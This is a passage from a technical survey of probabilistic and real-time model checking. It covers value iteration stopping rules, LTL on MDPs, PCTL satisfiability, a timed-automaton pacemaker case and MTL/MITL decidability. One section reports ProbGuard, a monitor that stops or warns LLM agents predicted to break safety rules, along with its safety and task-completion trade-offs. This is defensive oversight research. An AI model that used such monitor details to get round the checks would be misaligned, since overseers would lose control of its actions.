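*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that PRISM and its main rival, Storm, used value iteration by default. This method starts by giving the target the value 1 and every other state 0. In each round, it updates every state except the target. For each choice available in a state, it averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and it keeps the highest average as the state's new value. After k rounds, each value is the highest probability of reaching the target within k steps. The values rise towards the right answer but may never reach it exactly, so the tool needs a rule for when to stop.

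Tools usually stop iterating once no value changes by more than some small ε between two rounds. On the original Zeroconf chain with ε = 10⁻⁶, the largest change in the fourth round is 10⁻⁸, so the tool stops before any nonzero value has reached the start state. It therefore reports that the probability of a collision from that state is 0. This is within 10⁻⁶ of the true probability, but it is not accurate enough to check a bound of 10⁻⁹.

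The stopping rule can also produce an error much larger than its tolerance, because a value that changes slowly can still be far from its limit. Suppose that two devices already share an address. In each step, there is a chance of 10⁻⁷ that a packet reaches the wrong device, and the same chance that one of the devices leaves the network. By symmetry, the probability that a packet goes astray before a device leaves is 1/2. The first round of value iteration changes the value from 0 to 10⁻⁷. This change is less than 10⁻⁶, so the tool stops and reports 10⁻⁷. If the tool measured the change relative to the current value, it would stop after about 912,000 rounds and report 0.083, which is still far from 1/2. *Sound Value Iteration* notes that the problem also affects practical benchmarks.

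Interval iteration fixes this by calculating upper bounds as well. These start at 1, except where the target is unreachable, and fall towards the answer. The answer always lies between the lower and upper bounds, and the tool stops when they are less than ε apart at the initial state. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), two groups found this stopping rule independently, and before that no implementation could guarantee its accuracy, even for simple reachability. Interval iteration can take many more rounds, however. For the two devices with a shared address, the bounds need about 69 million rounds to come within 10⁻⁶ of each other, although solving a single linear equation gives the answer, 1/2, directly.

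On MDPs, the upper bounds can get stuck. Suppose a device can switch back and forth between two networks, A and B, and has one attempt to get an address, which it can make only on B and which succeeds with probability 1/2. Both networks start with an upper bound of 1. From A, moving to B looks best because B's bound is 1, and from B, moving to A looks best for the same reason. Neither bound ever falls, even though switching networks never gets the device an address. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) describes how to fix this by finding such cycles beforehand and collapsing each one into a single state. The merged state can only make the attempt, so its upper bound drops to 1/2.

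Optimistic value iteration avoids computing upper bounds in every round. As *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) explains, it runs ordinary value iteration for a while, adds ε to the result and guesses that the sum is an upper bound. The guess is valid if one more round raises none of its values. Otherwise, the tool continues with the lower bounds and guesses again later. In the example with the shared address, every guess below 1/2 fails this test. A guess that passes is a certificate, since anyone can repeat that one round without trusting the tool.

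### Step bounds written in binary

A requirement such as "within k steps" is short even when k is enormous. The number 10²⁰ takes 67 bits to write down, but value iteration needs 10²⁰ rounds, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion rounds per second. Some methods can evaluate k steps of a Markov chain in polynomial memory.

When a model leaves choices open, the best decision can depend on how many steps are left. For example, a slow but reliable route may be better early on, while a quick gamble may be better near the deadline. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proved that such policies can be as complicated as any computation of exponential length. Deciding whether a given action is the best first move for reaching a target within k steps is EXPTIME-complete if k is written in binary.

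In the proof, the values of the states act as the variables of a small program. A random step with probabilities of 1/2 adds two variables and halves the sum, and an open choice takes the larger of two variables. Balaji and colleagues show that these operations can simulate a Turing machine whose tape is encoded in the digits of the values. Each round of value iteration runs the program once.

Their theorem is about the best first move. They leave open how hard it is to decide whether some policy achieves a given expected reward, which is closer to what a PCTL bound requires. They also note that deciding whether a policy can reach the target within k steps with probability 1 takes only polynomial time. For deadlines of a few thousand steps, value iteration can compute every step.

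### LTL requirements on the same models

PCTL requires a probability bound in front of every temporal operator, which can make ordinary requirements awkward. Suppose that the manufacturer wants every conflict to end with the device getting an address of its own, except in one start out of a billion. With an LTL formula inside the bound, this is

P≥1−10⁻⁹(G (conflict → F ok)).

Runs that end in the error state violate the LTL formula, and so do endless runs that never reach "ok" or "error". The endless runs have total probability 0, so the probability of a violation equals the probability of a collision, and the requirement holds on the original chain. The closest PCTL formula is P≥1(G (conflict → P≥r(F ok))), which applies the inner bound separately in every state with a conflict. In the state probe 4, three probes have gone unanswered and the last one has a 1 per cent chance of failing,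 so the formula holds only for r up to about 0.99, however rarely a device reaches that state. Neither logic can express counterfactual probabilities, such as the chance that a fifth probe would have prevented a collision that did occur.

To check the LTL requirement, a tool again builds the product of the model with an automaton. Two automaton states are enough here, one for "nothing pending" and one for "conflict pending". With probability 1, a run of a finite chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that group infinitely often. In the product, such a group is good if the automaton accepts the runs that stay in it. The probability of satisfying the formula is the probability of reaching a good group, which the tool can find by solving linear equations.

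The automaton in this example is deterministic, meaning that what it has read so far determines its state. The Büchi automata used for the Remote Agent daemon are nondeterministic, which can give the wrong probability. For example, the formula F ok ∨ F error holds on the Zeroconf chain with probability 1. A nondeterministic automaton could begin by guessing which of the two will happen. It then accepts with a probability just below 1 if it guesses "ok", and with probability 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ if it guesses "error". Neither is correct, because the automaton must guess before the random outcome is known.

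In 1995 Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis showed how to check Markov chains without deterministic automata. For each temporal subformula, their method splits states into two copies, one for runs that satisfy the subformula from that state and one for runs that do not. It then adjusts the transition probabilities, which is possible because each state of a chain satisfies the subformula with a fixed probability. Each subformula can double the number of states, so the running time is singly exponential in the formula and polynomial in the chain. Deciding whether an LTL formula holds with probability 1 on a chain is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL model checking.

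In an MDP, these probabilities depend on the policy's future choices, so the states cannot be split in this way. A policy's choices also depend only on the past, so the automaton must be deterministic, as for ATL*, and can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

A network with n-bit addresses shows why. Suppose that devices announce their addresses one after another, that a newcomer then picks one, and that the formula is true if somebody has announced that address before. An LTL formula can express this by comparing the two addresses bit by bit, and its length grows only about as fast as n². A nondeterministic automaton guesses which announcement will matter and remembers the n bits of that address. A deterministic automaton must remember the whole set of announced addresses, because for any two different sets there is an address that belongs to only one of them. There are 2ⁿ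 addresses and therefore

2^(2ⁿ)

sets. For n = 4 that is 65,536, and for n = 5 it is more than four billion.

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved that LTL model checking on MDPs is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no method can avoid this growth in general. For a fixed formula, though, the running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP. The automaton then has a fixed number of states, so the product is larger than the MDP only by a constant factor, and a linear program finds the best probability on it. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives the same bounds for PRISM's whole specification language, doubly exponential in the formula and polynomial in the MDP. Most requirements follow simple patterns like the one about conflicts, whose automaton has two states.

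### PRISM and Storm

Storm and PRISM can both check PCTL and LTL on Markov chains and MDPs. *A storm is Coming* (2017), the paper that introduced Storm, compared them on 380 tasks from PRISM's benchmark suite. With eight gigabytes of memory, Storm solved 361 and PRISM 346, and Storm was faster on most tasks. These numbers are old and come from Storm's developers, but they suggest that both tools could already solve most of the standard problems. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), the report on the 2023 tool competition, explains that the organisers had turned to more complex properties and models because most research had moved to them.

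State explosion is still a problem for these tools. Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues write in *UMB* (2026) that probabilistic model checkers now very often list every state and transition explicitly in memory. Each transition takes at least twelve bytes if its probability takes eight and the number of its target state takes four. The experiments with Storm in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) had a memory limit of 16 gigabytes, which could hold at most about 1.4 billion such transitions. Forty components with four states each have about 10²⁴ combined states, far too many to store this way without some reduction.

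The range of models that can be checked has grown, however. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Storm on MDPs whose probabilities are known only to within an interval, and on MDPs where the controller sees only part of the state. With intervals, a modeller could allow any p between 0.01 and 0.1 in the Zeroconf model instead of two fixed values.

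### Markov chains learned from agents

The Zeroconf chain follows from the rules of the protocol. Nobody can write down such a chain for an LLM agent, but one can estimate it from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) does this to predict when an agent is about to break a safety rule. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the tool counts how often one state follows another. In the paper's example, 184 transitions began with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off. The stove was on in the next state in 31 of them, which gives a probability of about 17 per cent.

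While the agent runs, PRISM calculates the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state from its current state. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. A PRISM query took 430 milliseconds on average. Since the chain doesn't change during a run, the tool can calculate the answers for all states in advance, which brings the delay below 50 milliseconds for 32 states. Every additional fact can double the number of states.

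Wang and Wei tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024:

| Monitor | Runs with unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| warns the agent if the probability of staying safe is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| stops the agent if the probability is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| stops the agent if the probability is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |

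Warnings therefore cut unsafe behaviour by about two thirds, but also reduced the number of completed tasks by a fifth. Stopping the agent at the same threshold prevented almost all unsafe behaviour, but mostly because it kept the agent from doing the work. Dantas and colleagues found a similar trade-off in agents that carry out transactions, where blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safe and correct in most settings.

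Wang and Wei also tried the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use an LLM. The monitor gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.7 seconds ahead. But at the threshold that produced this figure, it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At the only threshold without false alarms, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead, and less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios.

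These probabilities are estimates without a guarantee of accuracy. Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculate that 95 per cent confidence that an estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving, and 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks. Even that many runs would not help if the chosen facts leave out something that matters, because the next step would then depend on more than the current state. Learned chains are also a poor basis for very small bounds. Supporting the Zeroconf requirement of 10⁻⁹ by observation alone would take about three billion starts without a collision.

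### Contradictory specifications

Probabilistic requirements can contradict each other. For example, P≥0.9(F ok) and P≥0.2(G ¬ok) cannot both hold, because no run satisfies both F ok and G ¬ok, and the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. Such conflicts are harder to spot when there are more requirements and nested bounds, so a tool that decides whether *any* model satisfies a given formula would be useful. This satisfiability problem is EXPTIME-complete for CTL. *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018) notes that it is also EXPTIME-complete for PCTL if the only bounds are "probability 0", "probability 1" and their negations.

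No algorithm can decide whether a PCTL formula with arbitrary bounds has a finite model. Chodil and Kučera (2024) proved this in *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable*, settling a question that had been open for almost 30 years. They also showed that the problem is even harder when infinite models are allowed.

The proof stores a whole number in the probabilities that the next state satisfies *a* and that it satisfies *b*. A fixed formula forces the chain to contain states for all the smaller numbers down to zero. Changing just two numerical constants in the formula can make its smallest model arbitrarily large. With two such counters, a formula can describe the steps of any computer program, and it has a finite model exactly when the program keeps returning to the same configurations. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational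 Tree Logic* (2025) extended the result to formulas whose only temporal operators are "eventually" and "always".

For any given number of states, an algorithm can still decide whether a model of that size exists, by turning the question into polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. A tool can try one state, then two, then three, and it will find a finite model if there is one. If the requirements contradict each other, the search never ends, so an engineer who has waited a week can't tell whether the specification is contradictory or just needs a larger model.

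Checking a *given* model still takes polynomial time. But a contradictory specification fails on every model, so engineers may keep redesigning a system when the fault lies in the requirements. One way to avoid this is to give every "until" a step limit. Whether a formula holds then depends on a limited number of steps in each run. Chodil and Kučera cite earlier work showing that a satisfiable formula of this kind always has a model of bounded size.

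A related problem is designing a controller to satisfy a PCTL formula. Finding a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching a target in a finite MDP takes polynomial time. But whether some policy satisfies an arbitrary PCTL formula is undecidable, as Chodil and Kučera also note, although it is decidable for some formulas whose probability bounds are only 0 and 1.

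## Real-time logics and a cardiac pacemaker

The logics covered so far can describe the order of events and the number of steps between them, but not the requirement that a heartbeat come within 1,000 milliseconds of the last one. Pacemakers must meet such requirements. In *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues (2012) checked a pacemaker together with a model of the heart. They used UPPAAL, a standard model checker for real-time systems, and worked from descriptions by the manufacturer Boston Scientific.

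### Five timers and a random heart

In each heartbeat the atria, the upper chambers, contract first. The ventricles follow and pump the blood out of the heart. A dual-chamber pacemaker has one lead in an atrium and one in a ventricle. It senses natural beats through these leads and sends an electrical pulse when a beat does not come in time. Five timers control it:

| Timer | Setting | What it does |
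|---|---|---|
| lower rate interval | 1,000 ms | limits the gap between two ventricular events (60 beats per minute) |
| atrioventricular interval | 150 ms | paces the ventricle if no beat follows an atrial event in this time |
| upper rate interval | 400 ms | holds back a ventricular pulse until this long after the last ventricular event (150 per minute) |
| atrial refractory period | 100 ms | stops the pacemaker from responding to atrial signals just after a ventricular event |
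| ventricular refractory period | 150 ms | filters out noise and early signals in the ventricle |

A ventricular event also starts a 50 ms blanking period, during which the pacemaker does not register atrial signals at all.

Jiang and colleagues modelled each timer as a timed automaton, a finite automaton with clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition can reset some clocks to zero and can have a guard, which is a condition that compares clocks with constants. In UPPAAL, a state, or location, can also have a time limit by which the automaton must leave it. The automaton below simplifies the one for the atrioventricular interval. Clock x measures the time since the last atrial event and clock y the time since the last ventricular event, so every ventricular beat or pulse resets y.

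| Location | Time limit | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| idle | none | atrial event: reset x, go to "wait" |
| wait | x ≤ 150 | natural ventricular beat: go to "idle" |
| | | x = 150 and y ≥ 400: pace, go to "idle" |
| | | x = 150 and y < 400: go to "hold" |
| hold | y ≤ 400 | natural ventricular beat: go to "idle" |
| | | y = 400: pace, go to "idle" |

The heart model has one automaton for the atria and one for the ventricles. Each produces a natural beat at any moment within a chosen interval after the last one. If that interval runs from zero to infinity, the model covers every possible input to the pacemaker, including ones no real heart would produce.

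For every heart, successive ventricular events had to come at most 1,000 ms apart, and the pacemaker had to wait at least 400 ms after a ventricular event before pacing the ventricle. For each requirement, the researchers added a monitor, an automaton that observes events without affecting them and has its own clock, so that UPPAAL could check the requirement as an invariant on that clock. The basic pacemaker met both requirements.

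### Fast rhythms that the pacemaker causes

A pacemaker can stay within the upper limit and still pace a patient unnecessarily at almost 150 beats per minute. Doctors call this pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, and the researchers examined two forms of it.

In the first form, the atria beat too fast, but the heart's own connection between the chambers filters out most of these beats, so the ventricles keep a normal rhythm. The pacemaker adds a second connection by pacing the ventricle after each atrial event it registers. The researchers set the natural ventricular interval to 500–800 ms, which needs no treatment. They then used UPPAAL to check for an endless run in which ventricular events are always at most 400 ms apart, and it found one.

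Real pacemakers use a mode-switch algorithm to guard against this. It counts up for each atrial interval shorter than 350 ms and down for each longer one. If the count reaches eight and is still positive eight ventricular events later, the pacemaker stops following the atria and paces only the ventricles.

Adding the algorithm allowed the heart rate to fall below the lower limit. In ventricle-only mode, the pacemaker times its next pulse from the last ventricular event, but after switching back it times the pulse from the last atrial event. If the atrial event that triggers the switch comes 999 ms after the last ventricular beat, the next pulse comes 150 ms after that. The gap between ventricular beats is then 1,149 ms, or about 52 beats per minute.

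The fast rhythm was also still possible. Even with every atrial interval between 100 and 200 ms, some runs never switched modes. In those runs, some atrial beats fell into the blanking period, so the pacemaker measured one interval of up to 400 ms instead of two short ones and counted down instead of up.

In the second form, a ventricular beat travels backwards to the atria, and the pacemaker mistakes it for a new atrial beat. It paces the ventricle, the pulse travels backwards too, and the loop continues. The first heart model produced atrial and ventricular beats independently, so UPPAAL correctly found no such loop in the model, even though it can occur in patients. After the researchers added conduction between the chambers, UPPAAL found the loop. It also confirmed that the pacemaker can end the loop by extending the atrial refractory period once, to 500 ms, after eight repetitions. This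 extension blocks the returning signal.

The model simplifies the manufacturer's countermeasure. Boston Scientific's algorithm compares each backward delay with earlier delays in the same patient, but UPPAAL cannot store old clock readings, so the researchers compared each delay with a fixed range. They also checked only one set of timer values. Even so, the errors they found are easy to confirm by hand from the timing rules. An earlier project on another manufacturer's firmware had less success because its combined model of firmware, hardware and heart ran into state explosion at high heart rates. In a follow-up paper, *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues call the heart model the biggest challenge, because it must be detailed enough to express physiological requirements and general enough to cover every input.

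### Clock regions

A clock can have infinitely many values, so the search methods for Kripke structures do not apply directly. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, solved this by grouping clock values that no automaton with the same constants can tell apart. For each clock x, let cₓ be the largest whole number with which any guard compares it. (If the guards use fractions, one can first multiply all constants by a common denominator.) Two assignments of values to the clocks belong to the same region if

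- each clock has the same whole part in both, or is above its cₓ in both;
- among the clocks that are not above their cₓ, the same ones have fractional part zero;
- the fractional parts of those clocks come in the same order.

The first two conditions determine which guards are true now, and the third determines which clock will reach a whole number next. For example, x = 0.3, y = 0.7 lies in the same region as x = 0.1, y = 0.2, since y reaches 1 first in both. With x = 0.7 and y = 0.3, x reaches 1 first, and a guard x = 1 may let the automaton leave before y reaches 1.

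With a set C of clocks, the number of regions is at most

|C|! × 2^|C| × ∏ (2cₓ + 2),

where the product runs over all clocks. The last factor counts the positions of a clock: cₓ + 1 whole numbers, cₓ gaps between them, and everything above cₓ. The other two factors allow for the possible orders of fractional parts. For two clocks with largest constant 10, the bound is 2 × 4 × 22² = 3,872 regions per location. It is generous, since an exact count gives 684. For three clocks with largest constant 1,000, the bound is 6 × 8 × 2,002³, or about 3.9 × 10¹¹.

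The bound depends heavily on the time unit. All the pacemaker's timer settings are multiples of 50 ms, so 1,000 ms can be counted as 20 units, which reduces the bound for three clocks to about 3.6 million. But with eight clocks, one for each of the five timers, each half of the heart and a monitor, the bound would be about 10²⁰ even in these units.

The region automaton has a state for each pair of a location and a region. As time passes, the clocks move through a fixed series of later regions. If one of these regions satisfies the guard of a transition, the automaton can take that transition and reset the clocks it names. The result is a finite graph, which a model checker can search for accepting cycles as it does for LTL. The search must also exclude runs in which infinitely many events happen within a finite time, so it requires each clock to be at zero or above its largest constant infinitely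 often.

Deciding whether a timed automaton has an accepting run is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because the guessing search used for products of components works here too, and a single region takes little memory to store. To prove hardness, Alur and Dill encode a Turing machine with n squares of tape in an automaton with 2n + 1 clocks. The automaton stores a symbol by resetting a clock at a particular time, such as three time units after a marker event for symbol number 3. When it processes the next configuration, it reads the symbol from the clock's value. Each square has two clocks, so the automaton can write the new configuration while it still reads the old one. John Fearnley and Marcin Jurdziński showed in 2013 that two clocks are enough for PSPACE-hardness if the constants are written in binary.

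### TCTL and zones

TCTL (timed computation tree logic) puts time bounds on the operators of CTL. The formula AG (atrial → AF≤550 ventricular) means that on all paths, every atrial event is followed by a ventricular event within 550 ms. Rajeev Alur, Costas Courcoubetis and David Dill proved that checking TCTL on timed automata is PSPACE-complete.

Their method adds one more clock, z, which starts from zero at the state where the checker evaluates a bounded operator. Checking AF≤550 ventricular then becomes an ordinary CTL question about whether every path in the region graph reaches a state where "ventricular" is true and z ≤ 550. The CTL labelling algorithm can answer this, but the region graph may be exponentially large. To save memory, the checker recomputes labels as needed instead of storing them. Whenever it needs the truth value of a subformula, it pauses the current search and starts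 another from the region it has reached. The number of paused searches is at most the nesting depth of the formula, and each stores only a few regions. Hardness follows from reachability, which is a special case of TCTL.

In practice, regions are too fine-grained, as the survey chapter *Model Checking Real-Time Systems* explains, and tools group many of them into zones. A zone is a set of clock values described by bounds on single clocks and on differences between two clocks. Suppose that an atrial event came between 200 and 800 ms after the last ventricular event, and the automaton in the example is now in "wait". The zone is

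0 ≤ x ≤ 150, 200 ≤ y − x ≤ 800.

Four inequalities describe the zone, which contains 247 regions in units of 50 ms and more than 540,000 in units of 1 ms. To let time pass, the tool drops the upper bounds on single clocks and keeps the bounds on differences between clocks. It then adds the bounds from the location's time limit or a guard. Any zone over eight clocks can be stored in a table of 81 numbers.

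The number of zones can be infinite, so a tool also needs a rule for discarding a new zone when an old one already covers everything that can happen from it. Akshay, Contractor and colleagues (2025), in *TEMPORA*, note that this comparison takes time quadratic in the number of clocks, but becomes NP-hard if guards may compare clocks with each other. Zones do not improve the worst case, and regions had outperformed them on certain classes of timed automata, which led Manini, Rossi and San Pietro (2026) to build a region-based library, Tarzan.

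According to *MightyPPL* (Ho, Krishna and colleagues, 2025), UPPAAL handles only a limited part of TCTL. That is why users write monitors, as the pacemaker researchers did. A monitor is a small program that can contain errors, so researchers have also looked for ways to check timed formulas directly.

### How exact delays copy a machine's memory

Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time intervals to the operators of LTL. The formula G (atrial → F_[0,550] ventricular) requires of a single run what the TCTL formula requires of all paths. MTL also allows exact delays. For example, G (req → F_=5 ack) requires an acknowledgement exactly five time units after every request.

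Exact delays make the logic undecidable, because they let a formula describe a computation with unlimited memory. The proof writes each configuration of a Turing machine as a row of events within one time unit. If the tape holds the symbols a, b, a, the events might occur at times 0.1, 0.25 and 0.7. The next configuration then occupies times 1.1, 1.25 and 1.7. For squares that the machine does not touch, formulas such as

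G (a → F_=1 a)

copy the symbol from one unit to the next, and a few similar formulas describe what happens near the machine's head. In the hardness proof for LTL, the formula has to count n steps ahead to do this, which limits the machine to n squares. With dense time there is no such limit, because any number of events fits into one unit.

Let ψ be the whole description, including the requirement that the machine halts. In a model where any event can happen at any time, some run satisfies ψ if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could check whether every run satisfies ¬ψ would therefore solve the halting problem.

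Timed automata also have exact guards, such as x = 150 in the pacemaker, yet checking them is decidable. An automaton with ten clocks can time at most ten delays at once, whereas the copying formula starts a new delay at every event. But a single clock can detect a copying error. The automaton guesses an event, starts the clock and confirms that no copy appears one unit later. Alur and Dill used this to build automata that accept every sequence of events except valid computations. So no algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton accepts every sequence of events, or whether one timed automaton allows all runs of another. If the specification is a deterministic timed automaton, the second question is in PSPACE.

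### Intervals instead of exact delays

Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is MTL without exact delays. This restriction seems mild, since no instrument is precise enough to show that two events are *exactly* five seconds apart. Rajeev Alur, Tomás Feder and Thomas Henzinger proved in 1996 that checking MITL specifications is EXPSPACE-complete.

Intervals help because one event can meet several obligations. Suppose that F_[10,20] q must hold at two moments, t₁ and t₂, and that t₂ comes between 5 and 6 time units after t₁. Ho and colleagues explain that a single q between t₂ + 10 and t₁ + 20 meets both obligations. Otherwise, two separate events must meet them, one before that stretch and one after it. The automaton can track such groups of obligations instead of starting a clock for each obligation.

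How many clocks this takes depends on how narrow the interval is. In the construction by Akshay and colleagues, whose clocks can also count down to a guessed event, "until" with the interval [b, c) needs 2N clocks in its main automaton, where

N = 1 + ⌈b / (c − b)⌉.

That is 4 clocks for [10, 20), 22 for [10, 11) and 2,002 for [1000, 1001). As the interval shrinks towards an exact delay, the number grows without limit. The exponential memory arises because the interval [2ⁿ, 2ⁿ + 1) takes only about 2n binary digits to write but needs more than 2ⁿ clocks, and checking a timed automaton takes memory polynomial in its size. If every interval starts at zero or has no upper end, the problem is only PSPACE-complete.

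### Finite runs, continuous observation and discrete time

The copying formula ensures that no symbol disappears, but it does not stop new ones from appearing. Whether MTL can rule out these insertions depends on when its formulas have truth values. Under *continuous* semantics, a formula has a truth value at every moment, so it can require that every moment without an event is followed by another such moment one unit later. Under *pointwise* semantics, a formula has a truth value only when an event occurs, so it cannot impose this requirement on the moments between events.

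Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell showed in 2005 that this weakness makes MTL decidable over finite runs under pointwise semantics. A machine whose memory can gain symbols at any time is too unreliable to carry out arbitrary computations, and an algorithm can decide whether it reaches a halting state. Their result contradicted claims in the literature. A year later they proved that the problem is undecidable over infinite runs, because a formula can then also require a state to recur for ever. Adding past operators would make it undecidable even over finite runs, because a formula could then exclude insertions by requiring every symbol to have an original exactly one unit earlier.

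| Logic | Kind of time | Finite runs | Infinite runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL, future operators only | dense, pointwise | decidable, Ackermannian | undecidable |
| MTL | dense, continuous | undecidable | undecidable |
| MTL | discrete | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| MITL | dense, pointwise or continuous | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

"Ackermannian" means that the computation required grows faster than any tower of exponentials, even one whose height is the size of the input. For an engineer, a problem this hard is little better than an undecidable one.

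In discrete time, events happen only at whole-numbered moments, and F_=5 q is five copies of X in front of q. MTL is then a shorthand for LTL, and checking it needs exponential memory because a constant such as 1,000 is short to write but stands for a thousand copies of X. Discrete time is also less accurate than continuous time. Alur and Dill give an automaton in which an event a occurs at every whole-numbered time and the following b comes sooner each time, for example after 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 units. If all times must be multiples of some fixed fraction, however small, the delays cannot keep shrinking and the automaton has no runs.

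Putting a fixed time limit on the run also makes MTL decidable. Ouaknine, Alexander Rabinovich and Worrell showed in 2009 that MTL is EXPSPACE-complete over any bounded stretch of dense time. The copying formula can then carry a configuration forward only a limited number of times.

### Exact delays at bounded cost

Checking is decidable for many specifications with exact delays. To refute G (req → F_=5 ack), a checker needs only one clock, because it has to find just one request with no acknowledgement exactly five time units later. Deciding whether some run satisfies the formula is harder, because the checker would have to time every request from the last five units at once.

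Patricia Bouyer, Nicolas Markey, Ouaknine and Worrell used this difference to define a fragment of MTL in 2007. Roughly, it allows an exact delay wherever a counterexample requires tracking such delays for only a limited time. Model checking for the fragment is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is no harder than for MITL in the worst case, although this bound does not extend to satisfiability. Ouaknine and Worrell had already shown in 2005 that model checking over infinite runs is decidable for a fragment that expresses safety properties, including time-bounded responses, but its complexity has no comparable bound.

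### MITL tools since 2024

The first practical tool for all future operators of MITL, MightyL, came out in 2017, more than two decades after the theory. It translates formulas into timed automata, but the number of states grows exponentially when an interval has both a lower and an upper bound. *MITL Model Checking via Generalized Timed Automata and a New Liveness Algorithm* (Akshay, Gastin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a translation with exponentially fewer locations for the timed "until". It uses clocks that start at a guessed negative value and reach zero when the predicted event is due.

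Tempora, the tool that grew out of this work, decides whether a formula can be true and also checks models. Akshay, Contractor and their co-authors compared it with MightyL on 72 formulas, with a limit of 300 seconds per formula. Among the formulas that both tools accept, Tempora was faster on all of them for finite runs and on all but two for infinite runs. On infinite runs, Tempora ran out of time on four formulas, while the MightyL toolchain ran out of time or crashed on 18.

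Past operators required much less time and memory than future ones. A formula with three nested "since" operators took 30 milliseconds and 1,303 stored nodes, while the same formula with "until" took 9 seconds and 299,130 nodes. An automaton can record what has already happened, but it has to guess what will happen and then test the guess.

MightyPPL, the successor to MightyL, adds past operators and a way to require several events in a given order within one interval. The 2025 paper's example is a driver who must collect a pizza and bring it to the customer within 15 minutes. MITL on its own cannot even require that an event occur twice within the next ten time units. In *MightyPPL*, Ho, Krishna and colleagues (2026) extended the tool to some exact delays, including G (p → F_=5 q). In one test, a lamp blinks when someone presses a button and then three more times, exactly one time unit apart.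 MightyPPL checked each of ten requirements in under 0.4 seconds, including one that the lamp blink exactly three units after the last press.

Both groups also used Fischer's protocol, in which processes take turns in a critical section by waiting for fixed times. These are Ho and colleagues' results for three processes, with a limit of 600 seconds:

| Requirement | True? | Tempora | MightyPPL |
|---|---|---|---|
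| a process enters within 10 units of its request | no | 485 s | 0.03 s |
| after entering, a process does not enter twice more within 10 units | yes | not supported | 162 s |
| an initial request comes before every entry | yes | 33 s | timeout |

MightyPPL's fastest result is for a false requirement, which a tool can stop checking at the first counterexample. With four processes, MightyPPL finished checking only that requirement out of the six tested, and Tempora finished none. Ho and colleagues, who developed MightyPPL, also report that Tempora gave wrong answers on several tests. An independent comparison would be more convincing, but a wrong answer is worse than a timeout. Neither tool's experiments include certificates that a separate program could check.

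In Tempora's own tests on Fischer's protocol, checking time grew quickly with the size of the model. Checking that process 1 starts waiting within 20 time units of its request took 0.2 seconds with three processes and 5.7 seconds with four, about 26 times as long for the same formula.

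## Signal temporal logic and an engine fuel controller

MITL can require that one event follow another within 550 milliseconds, but its basic facts are only true or false. Many controllers have to keep a continuously changing quantity near a target. In a petrol engine, one such quantity is the air-fuel ratio, the mass of air in the cylinders divided by the mass of fuel. The catalytic converter cleans the exhaust best when this ratio is about 14.7. In *Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark*, Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues (2014) published three models of a controller for the ratio and a list of requirements. They worked for Toyota and wanted to give researchers a realistic problem, since most industrial models are secret or too complex for academic tools.

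The fuel controller's requirements are written in signal temporal logic (STL), which takes its timed operators from MITL and replaces the atomic propositions with inequalities over real-valued signals.

### The controller and two of its requirements

The driver sets the throttle angle θ, and the controller decides how much fuel to inject. It has four modes:

- **Startup** lasts ten seconds. The oxygen sensor in the exhaust is still too cold to be accurate, so the controller relies on an estimate of the air flow.
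- **Normal** mode also uses the sensor to correct errors.
- **Power** mode begins when the throttle opens beyond 70 degrees and ends when it falls below 50. The target drops to 12.5 and the controller ignores the sensor.
- **Fault** mode begins when the sensor fails and never ends. The controller again works without the sensor.

The most detailed model includes lookup tables and a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before exhaust gas reaches the sensor. The second model leaves these out, and the third also replaces all the equations with polynomials. Jin and colleagues simplified the models by hand and do not guarantee that the simpler ones behave like the detailed one.

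Let λ be the air-fuel ratio and µ = (λ − 14.7) / 14.7 its relative error. In normal mode, the overshoot requirement is

G_[11,T] (|µ| < 0.05),

where T is the end of the simulation. The first 11 seconds cover the startup mode and one second for the controller to settle. After that, the ratio must stay between about 14.0 and 15.4. The test inputs open and close the throttle in regular pulses with period ζ, and the settling requirement is

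G_[11,T] (rise ∨ fall → G_[1,ζ/2] (|µ| < 0.02)).

From one second after each throttle change until the next change, the error must stay below 2 per cent. "Rise" is short for (θ = 8.8) ∧ F_[0,0.02] (θ = a), which means the throttle goes from 8.8 degrees to a larger angle a within 0.02 seconds. "Fall" is the reverse.

### Syntax and robustness

Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced STL in 2004. Its formulas are

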